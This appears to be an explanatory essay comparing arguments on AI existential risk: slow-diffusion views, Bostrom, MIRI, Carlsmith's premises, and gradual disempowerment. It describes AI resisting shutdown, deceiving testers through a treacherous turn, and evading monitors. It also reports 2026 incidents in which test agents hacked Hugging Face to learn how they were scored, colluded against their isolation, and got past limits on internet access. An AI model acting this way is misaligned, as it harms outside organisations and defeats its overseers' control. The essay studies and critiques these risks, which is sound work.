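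"AI as Normal Technology" concedes that in chess, a person working with an AI can hardly do better than accept the machine's move. But it suggests that few activities are like this, and it predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people with simple software at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers would not clearly refute the second prediction, because people often give to charity willingly.

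Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected our ancestors for forecasting elections, so there is no reason to think humans are close to the limit of forecasting ability. In the AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they meant trained teams with tools and good data, and that biology does not fix what such teams can do. This answers the objection about evolution, but only a contest between such teams and the best AI systems could show that the limit is near.

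Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason is that they consider catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero. They want more research on it but oppose drastic measures in the meantime. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it was on course. More observation will probably not settle a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war in the same way. The asteroid is an awkward example, because measuring it was inexpensive and there were seven years left, whereas a misaligned AI might leave much less time between the decisive evidence and the damage.

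### Control without solving alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop AI systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. People who worry about superintelligence often assume instead that nobody could restrain it, so everything depends on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow most of their methods from older engineering. For example, an operator can give a program access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, or install a circuit breaker that halts it when it crosses a limit. Auditors can examine it before release, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can monitor it afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of this kind of control, much as factory work went from manual labour to supervising machines.

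"AI as Normal Technology" argues that market pressure will be the main reason companies keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Its best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. The paper acknowledges that market pressure did not make social media companies similarly careful. People know whom to blame for a car crash, but researchers still argue about what harm news feeds do, and regulators were slow to act.

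"AI as Normal Technology" applies the same reasoning to the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI told to make paperclips that seizes the world's resources to do so. It argues that a robot that took orders so literally would steal paperclips from a shop or ignore traffic laws on its way there, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it real power.

Gradual adoption helps catch systems that fail visibly. A deceptive system would behave well in small jobs to get bigger ones, so a probation period would not catch it. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can look inside their systems and use other AIs to detect lies. Those methods may work, but safety would then depend on them rather than on gradual adoption. Gradual adoption offers even less protection inside an AI company, which can use its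 newest model for its own research before any customer or regulator has seen it. Agent-4 does its damage from that position in *AI 2027*. "AI as Normal Technology" also excludes military AI, which plays a large part in *AI 2027*.

### Resilience and its price

If the danger lies mainly in how people use AI, limiting who may develop it makes less sense. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "nonproliferation" for policies that restrict powerful AI to a few organisations or people, such as licences for developers, export controls, or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and limit the damage.

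"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks an employee into giving away a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training the model to refuse either blocks honest users or fails to stop criminals. Email filters and browser warnings work better. The paper also argues that restrictions on building AI would have to become ever harsher, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training is getting cheaper. If only a few models remained, a flaw in one would expose everybody who depended on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

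Most of the policies proposed in "AI as Normal Technology" would help whether AI remains a normal technology or becomes superintelligent. They include protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reports, and more technical expertise in government. But the paper acknowledges that promoting open models and strong competition, which would spread power if AI is normal, could backfire by making a superintelligence harder to control. It recommends going ahead cautiously while being ready to change course. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, notes that the paper's argument does not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

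In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but thought its dangers abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government measures. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that their claims about jobs and misuse rest on different arguments. Their argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion, but their argument about misuse cannot, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm. The misuse argument depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on whether governments invest in defence.

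Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow diffusion does not protect against the first criminal to get hold of a dangerous capability. They are not confident that governments will build resilience, and they warn that if policymakers keep neglecting it, events may force them into restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective. They do accept some milder measures, such as voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

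### The exchange with the AI 2027 authors

The AI Futures Project's long reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will diffuse slowly, that control without alignment is enough, and that "speculative" risks can be set aside. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the reply mostly did not address what they had argued.

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both groups looked for near-term predictions they strongly disagreed on and were surprised to find none. In November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do, but faster and more cheaply. This is a stricter definition than most definitions of AGI.

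Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within ten years. They think AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still fail to book a flight in 2029. They agree that alignment is unsolved, that current AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They disagree on the following points.

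| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon; people will still do many jobs better for at least 50 years |
| Can a company build it in the laboratory? | Yes, and progress speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research | No, it needs feedback from real use, which takes time |
| Are other controls enough without alignment? | For weaker systems, but probably not for strong AGI | They should manage the effects of deployment, with alignment as a help |

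This agreement makes it harder for events to settle the dispute soon. If both sides expect offices in early 2029 to look much as they did in 2025, finding that they do would not support one side over the other.

Most of the limits on how fast AI spreads are weak in automated AI R&D. The company that invents the tool also uses it, its engineers want it, no regulator has to approve it, and developers can try again when a program fails a test. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra describes the limit that might remain as two delays: developers must wait for a product to meet real-world failures it can learn from, and people may not want to be guinea pigs in the meantime. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* likewise treats whether anyone can develop AGI in an "ivory tower" as central to the slow view.

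The *AI 2027* side has a strong argument if its premise is right that AI will learn on the job as well as top humans do. A firm does not rebuild its factory when it hires a capable person, who learns the unwritten rules within months. AI that learned this way might spread through the economy more as new staff do than as electric motors did. Laws and customer distrust would still slow it down, but firms could skip much of the redesign. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this premise because they expect that kind of learning to come slowly, one sector at a time. They concede, in a footnote to their AI as Normal Technology guide, that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself.

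### What the figures on use show

Early figures on generative AI fit the slow view when use is measured by hours rather than by number of users. A survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years. But AI took up just 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, for an estimated gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that people produce about a quarter more in an hour with AI than in an hour without it, so the total gain was small because they used AI for so few hours.

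Doctors also changed their habits slowly. In an American Medical Association survey, 11 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and 12 per cent did in 2024.

The AI as Normal Technology guide also reports that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users tried one on any given day. In August 2025 GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically, and use rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably take this as a sign that products matter more than raw capability, but it also shows a company removing a barrier to adoption with a single update.

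The American economy still looked ordinary in May 2026. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of Thompson's evidence, growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. This is evidence against predictions of immediate mass unemployment, but it is little help in judging *AI 2027*, which did not predict that such figures would look very different by then.

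AI researchers also expect a long gap between what AI can do and what it is used to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a large 2023 survey of AI experts. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years, longer than electricity took. But a year earlier the medians were 2060 and 2164, so the gap had shrunk by 35 years. The answers also shift by 10 to 15 years with the wording of the question, so they are weak support for any timetable.

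The growing independence of AI agents challenges the slow view most. The joint statement had said that before strong AGI, AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that Google released neither the code nor the logs, and that the agents may have copied one of the simple operating systems students often write. But they also count the experiment as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

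That is not yet good enough for an employer to leave the work unchecked. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a recent paper whose coauthors include Kapoor and Narayanan proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy. If an agent gets nine invoices in ten right but gives no sign of which one is wrong, somebody still has to check all ten.

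## Loss of control as the default outcome: Bostrom, MIRI and Carlsmith

Narayanan and Kapoor take their default from the history of inventions. Other writers reason from how highly intelligent agents are likely to behave, and conclude that people will lose control of these agents unless they make a special effort to prevent it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, gave this argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California, now holds a much more confident version. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument into six premises, gave each a probability, and calculated a probability of about 5 per cent that all six are true.

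### Bostrom's three steps

The eighth chapter of Bostrom's book has the title "Is the default outcome doom?" and combines three claims from earlier chapters.

The first claim is what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing, but doesn't lead it to conclude that it ought to win. The thesis counters the expectation that a wise machine will be kind, but it doesn't establish how likely an unkind one is. As Carlsmith notes, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, intelligence and good goals could still go together in practice.

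Bostrom's second claim, which he calls instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and one whose goal is to cure malaria will both achieve less if somebody switches them off, so both have a reason to prevent it. They also have reasons to protect their goals from being changed, improve their own thinking, develop better technology and gather resources.

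These two claims would matter little if the machine were weak. The third claim is that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and resources large enough to dominate the world. This is most plausible if takeoff is too fast for competitors to catch up. People often support the claim by comparing humans with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on us because we are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can influence how they build AI.

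Together, the three claims describe a machine that can shape the future, has no particular reason to share human goals, and has a reason to take whatever resources it can get. Humans need many of those resources to live, so the machine could kill them by taking those resources, even if it did not hate them.

Bostrom uses what he calls the treacherous turn to argue that testing a machine before release might not reveal bad goals. He imagines decades in which early AI systems cause accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic, and smarter systems cause fewer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, so when a very intelligent system behaves well in a closed environment, they release it. But a system with bad goals would also behave well while it was weak if it understood, as Narayanan and Kapoor's clumsy paperclip robot does not, that misbehaving would get it shut down.

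Developers also can't avoid the problem just by choosing a goal that sounds harmless. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. An AI told to make exactly a million paperclips might go on gathering resources to recount them, because it could never be certain it had made the right number.

Bostrom's "default" is what the first section called an argued default, the outcome to expect without special effort. He spends much of the rest of the book on what that effort might be, including ways to limit what an AI can do and to give it better goals. The chapter title is therefore not a forecast that humanity is doomed.

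### MIRI: a known end and an unknown path

MIRI keeps the condition but is far more confident about what follows from it. In *The Problem* (2024), its researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current understanding and methods. They would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. They also think a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe, and the main way they see is "to not build ASI [artificial superintelligence] at all".

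*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* spells out the condition. It concerns AGI that is good at science and engineering, and it has three premises, each stated as "a strong default, absent alignment breakthroughs":

- Such an AI will not value human survival for its own sake.
- If it does not value human survival and understands its situation, it will want to kill all humans if it can.
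- Developers will soon make it capable enough to do so. (This premise also assumes no breakthrough in global coordination.)

The conclusion is that disaster is very likely if breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

For the third premise, MIRI relies partly on the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. MIRI also points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will stop at human level, but Go is an easy case for rapid progress, because a program can play itself millions of times and can determine the winner every time.

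Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, made the case to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second part of the book tells a story in which AI destroys humanity, but the story "isn't a prediction", according to the online supplement, *Resources for Part II*. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know only the outcome, because they think many paths lead to it. Their story therefore has a very different purpose from *AI 2027*, which was an attempt to get the path right as well.

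Quirk's review *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the book's two main illustrations. You can predict that your lottery ticket will lose without being able to predict the winning numbers, and you can be certain that an ice cube will melt in hot water without being able to calculate where each molecule will go. *The Problem* applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humans, so not knowing which goal it will have is no reason to expect a good result.

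This is right about predictions in general, but it does not settle the case of AI. We know a lottery's odds from its rules and we have all seen ice melt, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. Developers also do not pick an AI's goals at random. They train it on human writing and reward it for behaviour that people like. MIRI thinks this training is very likely to produce the wrong goals anyway, and its case depends on that claim, which counting possible goals cannot prove. A review in Lawfare names three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists.

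### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who then worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted an argument that people could dispute one step at a time. His premises concern what he calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Planning:** they make and carry out plans, using a model of the world.
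- **Strategic awareness:** their model is accurate enough to show what they would gain from having power over people.

Such a system could fall well short of superintelligence. Carlsmith also relies less than Bostrom on a very rapid takeoff or a single AI that dominates the world, because the failures of many systems could add up.

Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and the last column multiplies them as it goes down.

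| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
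| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith hesitates most over premises 3 and 5. On premise 3, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that is safe in every situation. But a system only has to be safe in the situations it meets, and developers can control many of these. Testing should also reveal many faults unless the system deliberately hides them, and he regards such hiding as a fairly specific kind of behaviour.

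On premise 5, he points out that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far from the defeat of humanity. He expects earlier and smaller failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. People have held back from technologies before. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and nobody clones humans. But such correction could fail if AI improves too quickly, or if careful companies lose business to careless ones.

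Small changes to the probabilities have a large effect on the product. A reader who gives each premise 90 per cent gets 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, while one who gives each 80 per cent gets about 26 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He regards his estimate as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, for example if somebody deployed a dangerous system by accident. But he also worries that it may be too high, because the whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go" and most of the people he discusses it with are already worried about AI. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

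Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith's account of the project, gives their figures from May 2023. They were higher than his on the first three premises (80, 90 and 58 per cent) and much lower on the last three (25, 5 and 40). The superforecasters therefore gave about twice his probability that the world would want these systems and find them hard to make safe, but they expected people to contain the damage. Their overall figure was 1 per cent. Carlsmith became only somewhat more sceptical, partly because he found few of their written arguments persuasive and partly because he regards premise 6 as a question of ethics more than forecasting.

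### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that arguments with many steps, like Carlsmith's, produce numbers that are too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One example is a calculation about Donald Trump by the American statistician Nate Silver. In 2015 Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive to become the Republican candidate for president, suggested even odds for each, and got about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. Anyone who survived the first three stages had strengths that would help in the other three, so the later odds should have been much better than even. (A single case can't prove the fallacy, since things with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen.)

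Multiplying the steps' probabilities as if they were independent can greatly understate the risk. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and disaster requires four steps. Each step has a 90 per cent chance if alignment is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy. Each step's overall chance is therefore 50 per cent, and 0.5⁴ is about 6 per cent. But the true chance of disaster is half of 0.9⁴ plus half of 0.1⁴, or about 33 per cent. Each step that happens is evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the next step more likely, so the correct numbers to multiply are 50, 82, 89 and 90 per cent.

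Multiplying the premises' probabilities is exact when each one is estimated assuming the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith tried to do this, and writes, for instance, that premise 4 becomes much more likely once premises 2 and 3 are true. He also redid the estimate with only three premises and again got about 5 per cent, though he admits that he was used to thinking in six by then. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that refusing to divide a claim into steps also has a risk, because it can hide how many things have to be true. The superforecasters' figures suggest that dividing the claim may bias the estimate downward. Their six medians multiply to about 0.2 per cent, a fifth of their overall figure, although the product of a group's medians need not match its overall figure even if every member is consistent.

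However, the fallacy explains little of the gap between Carlsmith and MIRI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) gave his own probabilities for three premises, which can be compared with Carlsmith's short version.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
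| Deployed systems take power from humans on a catastrophic scale | 20% | 95% |
| Product | about 5% | about 77% |

Soares multiplied his probabilities as Carlsmith did and got 77 per cent, about 17 times Carlsmith's result. Nearly all of the difference comes from the second and third premises. Soares thought 77 per cent was still too low, partly because of the fallacy, but the two would disagree sharply even without it.

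MIRI and Carlsmith are also partly answering different questions. MIRI's claim is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, while Carlsmith's 5 per cent allows for the possibility that nobody builds APS systems by 2070 or has much reason to. His figure rises to about 10 per cent if his first two premises are assumed to be true, and to about 25 per cent if the third is as well.

### Many routes to disaster, and to survival

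Soares's second objection is that disaster does not need a long chain of events. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts conjunctive models like Carlsmith's, in which catastrophe requires every condition to be true, with disjunctive models like Soares's, in which any one of several conditions is enough.

Soares's 2022 essay *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* argues that many separate things have to go right for humanity to survive, including technical solutions, good teamwork among developers and global coordination. He puts the chance of ruin above 90 per cent. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies similar reasoning to the claim that AI will quickly outperform people. Either speed or mathematical ability might be enough, so the claim doesn't depend on any single advantage.

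Leaving out a route to catastrophe lowers a model's estimate of the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes one that Carlsmith's premises omit, in which an AI takes over with goals that match human welfare at the time, and rapid economic growth then causes severe climate change. People want to change course, but the AI resists. With invented probabilities of 80 per cent that AI arrives, 50 per cent that it then takes over, 50 per cent that it is aligned when it does, and 20 per cent that it then goes wrong in this way, the route adds four percentage points to the risk. Carlsmith also leaves out a slow loss of human influence without any takeover.

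But routes that depend on the same condition should not be counted as separate chances. An AI might take power through hacking, blackmail or new weapons, but only if it is misaligned. The number of routes therefore affects Carlsmith's premise 5 but not his premise 3. Even if premise 5 were certain, his estimate would rise only from 5 to about 13 per cent. Reaching MIRI's conclusion also requires believing that alignment is very hard.

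In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) start from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways humanity could survive because one of these premises fails. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming that powerful, or governments could ban the research. Powerful AI could have goals that do not lead it to destroy us, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply to them, points out that most people start from the opposite assumption, that humanity will survive, and then ask what could destroy it.

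A model that starts from destruction can give it a low or a high probability, depending on the chance assigned to each of the four routes to survival. If each route has a 50 per cent chance of saving humanity when the others have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If each has only a 10 per cent chance, the chance of destruction is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

The routes to survival also depend on each other. Better tools for seeing what an AI is planning would help with both alignment and detection, and if nobody can build such tools, both become less likely.

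Simply multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also understate the chance of survival, because a civilisation competent enough to manage one step will probably manage the others. Soares raises this objection in his 2022 essay, asking whether he is guilty of the "dual fallacy". He also concedes that some of his requirements can replace each other, since a good enough technical solution would reduce the need for global coordination.

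The time limit also matters. Carlsmith stops in 2070, so a world still in danger that year counts as a success. In their responses to critics, Cappelen and colleagues consider alignment failures over thousands of years. A safeguard that works 99 years in 100 would probably last until 2070, but it would almost certainly fail within a thousand years.

### What 81 peer-reviewed papers take for granted

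Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the assumptions behind academic work on existential risk from AI. They searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 items. They removed 45 duplicates and checked the abstracts of the other 188, which left 110 to read in full. They then excluded 29 that did not meet their criteria, leaving 81. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

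Bareis and colleagues found that many papers define AI by comparing it with humans, often through games and benchmarks. A considerable share assume that AI will become conscious or self-aware, and some take this for granted. Estimates of dates and probabilities are very common. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while another suggests that AI agents built on language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make speculation look objective.

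Bareis and colleagues' most important finding is that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment and politics that AI development depends on. One exception is a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and falling research productivity will slow AI down. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise.

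That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The review covers what the two databases index, which includes some book chapters but leaves out most books, preprints and forum posts, where much of this debate takes place. Bostrom's book, Carlsmith's report and nearly everything by MIRI fall outside such a search, and the cut-off date also excludes *AI 2027*. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases do not cover every publication or, it seems, every scientific view. They give few counts, so a reader cannot tell whether "a considerable proportion" means 20 papers or 50.

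Their criticism about consciousness does not affect the arguments in this section. Bostrom's machine needs goals and the ability to plan, and none of Carlsmith's premises mentions consciousness. The criticism about material limits is stronger. Carlsmith discusses competition, regulation and the response to accidents at length, but he takes the 65 per cent for his first premise from forecasts that he does not defend in the report. MIRI's comparison of transistors with neurons covers what hardware could do, but not who will pay for it or where the electricity will come from.

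### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that had been set up wrongly.

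These incidents support Carlsmith's first two premises. The agents could plan and hack, and companies clearly want to build such systems. The agents also sought access that nobody had told them to seek, apparently because it would help with their task, which fits Bostrom's second claim.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's argument into narrower claims. One is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for this, since agents that try to learn how a test is scored presumably know they are in a test. Another is that misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. The attack supports this only weakly, since breaking into a company to do well in a test is very different from seeking lasting control over people.

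The incidents support premise 3 only in part. They show that current training and isolation do not reliably keep agents within their limits, but not that a reliable method would be much harder to find, and in Anthropic's case the fault lay partly in how people had set up the tests. Premise 4 requires deployed systems and a trillion dollars of damage, whereas these incidents happened in tests and caused nothing on that scale. Premise 6 is a judgement about value, so the incidents cannot settle it.

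The incidents could be evidence for or against premise 5. They are the kind of early warning that Carlsmith hoped would lead people to correct the problem, and OpenAI did respond, pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks in August. But on 20 September an agent in one of its training runs got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI found out and stopped the run. An agent capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn would avoid doing anything so easy to notice, so incidents that people caught cannot show how they would cope with a treacherous turn.

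## Gradual disempowerment: a future without a takeover event

Carlsmith's argument depends on AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI seeks power in this way or deceives anyone, and without a takeover event. In this scenario, firms, governments and individuals hand work and decisions to AI because it performs better or costs less, until people can no longer command resources or influence what happens.

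### Removing the need for people

Kulveit and colleagues arrive at this future by analysing incentives. They ask what makes large social systems give people roughly what they want, and what would happen if that cause disappeared. Part of the answer is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But the systems also need human work and thought to function, so whoever runs them has a reason to keep people alive, educated and fairly content. They think this dependence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it. They then consider how the economy, culture and the state would each change without it.

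In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Farmers, hauliers and baristas produce a cup of coffee mainly because they are paid to, and the customer can afford it mainly because she is paid for her own work. If AI does the work instead, the wages stop, and firms make money by serving whoever can still spend. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people could move to other work, but AI could eventually compete at nearly all mental work. People will also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so employers will need AI even sooner.

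Culture has had a different safeguard. Some ideas spread because they help people and others because they exploit human weaknesses, but a community that adopted a very destructive idea tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the idea disappeared with it. If AI systems write, recommend and even consume most of what circulates, ideas can spread without depending on healthy human communities. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. The example shows that behaviour can pass between AI systems through public text, although in this case people posted the text.

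States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs human police has to consider which orders they might refuse. The main evidence for what happens without this dependence comes from rentier states, which live on revenue from oil or something similar and can more easily ignore their citizens. This evidence is limited. Norway has a large oil income and is a democracy, so a state can do without much of its citizens' tax money and still answer to them. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, so no existing country shows what a government would do if it did not need people at all.

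For each system, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can lose even the basics.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer but direct a shrinking share of it | AI outbids people for land, energy and materials |
| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins, like Indigenous cultures in North America today | AI-made culture manipulates people or means nothing to them |
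| State | People still vote, but AI drafts and applies the laws | The state protects itself and treats people as a security risk |

Relative disempowerment could look like prosperity. Suppose, in an invented example, that people start with all of the economy's income, and that their income then grows by 2 per cent a year while the whole economy grows by 10 per cent. After 20 years their income is about 1.5 times what it was at the start, but it makes up only 22 per cent of all income. After 50 years it is 2.7 times what it was at the start and makes up about 2 per cent.

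### How one failure spreads to the next

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can influence each other in harmful ways just as easily as they can keep each other in check. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

Fixing a problem in one part of society can also weaken another part. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everybody an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on payments from a government that no longer relies on their taxes. If citizens demand more direct democracy to protect themselves, policy depends more on public opinion, which AI-made media may be shaping. If the government regulates the media to prevent that, it gains power over what voters know.

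Kulveit complains in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) that people make these proposals one at a time. They say the state will redistribute the money, then that democratic culture will restrain the state, and then that some economic or political measure will protect the culture. Each answer is reasonable but assumes that the next system still works. His complaint is fair if all three systems weaken at about the same time. If wages fell decades before governments stopped responding to citizens, there would be time to build more durable protections. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a detailed critique of the argument, suggests that the state could use taxes on AI to give everybody capital, require them to keep it invested, and let them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year, though they would still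 need courts to enforce their ownership.

### Christiano's whimper and Critch's production web

The idea of a slow catastrophe is older than the 2025 paper. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano started from the fact that AI learns by trial and error, which works best for goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than crime itself, and easier to persuade a voter than to help him work out whom to vote for. In his scenario, as AI improves, police forces, companies and legislatures get much better at reaching the measurable goals, and human reasoning about what people actually want loses influence.

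Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and added a second part that ends with a bang. Training may happen to produce AI systems that seek influence, and while they are weak, they can best gain it by being useful. Society comes to rely on them. Then a war or a cyberattack makes a few of them fail, the failures spread, and people cannot recover. Christiano presented both parts as results of developers failing to make AI pursue the goals the developers intend.

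Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, blamed competition among the users of AI systems rather than the systems themselves. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a "production web". Companies buy software that automates management, and those that do without it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, too fast for regulators to follow, while the public enjoys cheap goods and dismissed workers receive generous payments. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are harmful, people depend on them too much to stop them. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

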